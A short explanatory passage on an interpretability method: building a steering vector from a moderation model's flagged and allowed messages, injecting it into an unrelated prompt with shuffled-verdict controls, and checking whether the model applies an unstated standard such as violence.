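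A tester could get closer to the concept the model uses by building the vector from the model's verdicts. She would average the activations for messages the model flagged, subtract the average for similar messages it let through, and inject the result while the model handled an unrelated prompt. If the model kept answering "violence", and vectors made from shuffled verdicts didn't produce the same answer, violence would be a candidate for the standard that the model applied but left out of its definition. She would still have to test this on boundary cases, because the vector would also contain every other difference between the two sets of messages.
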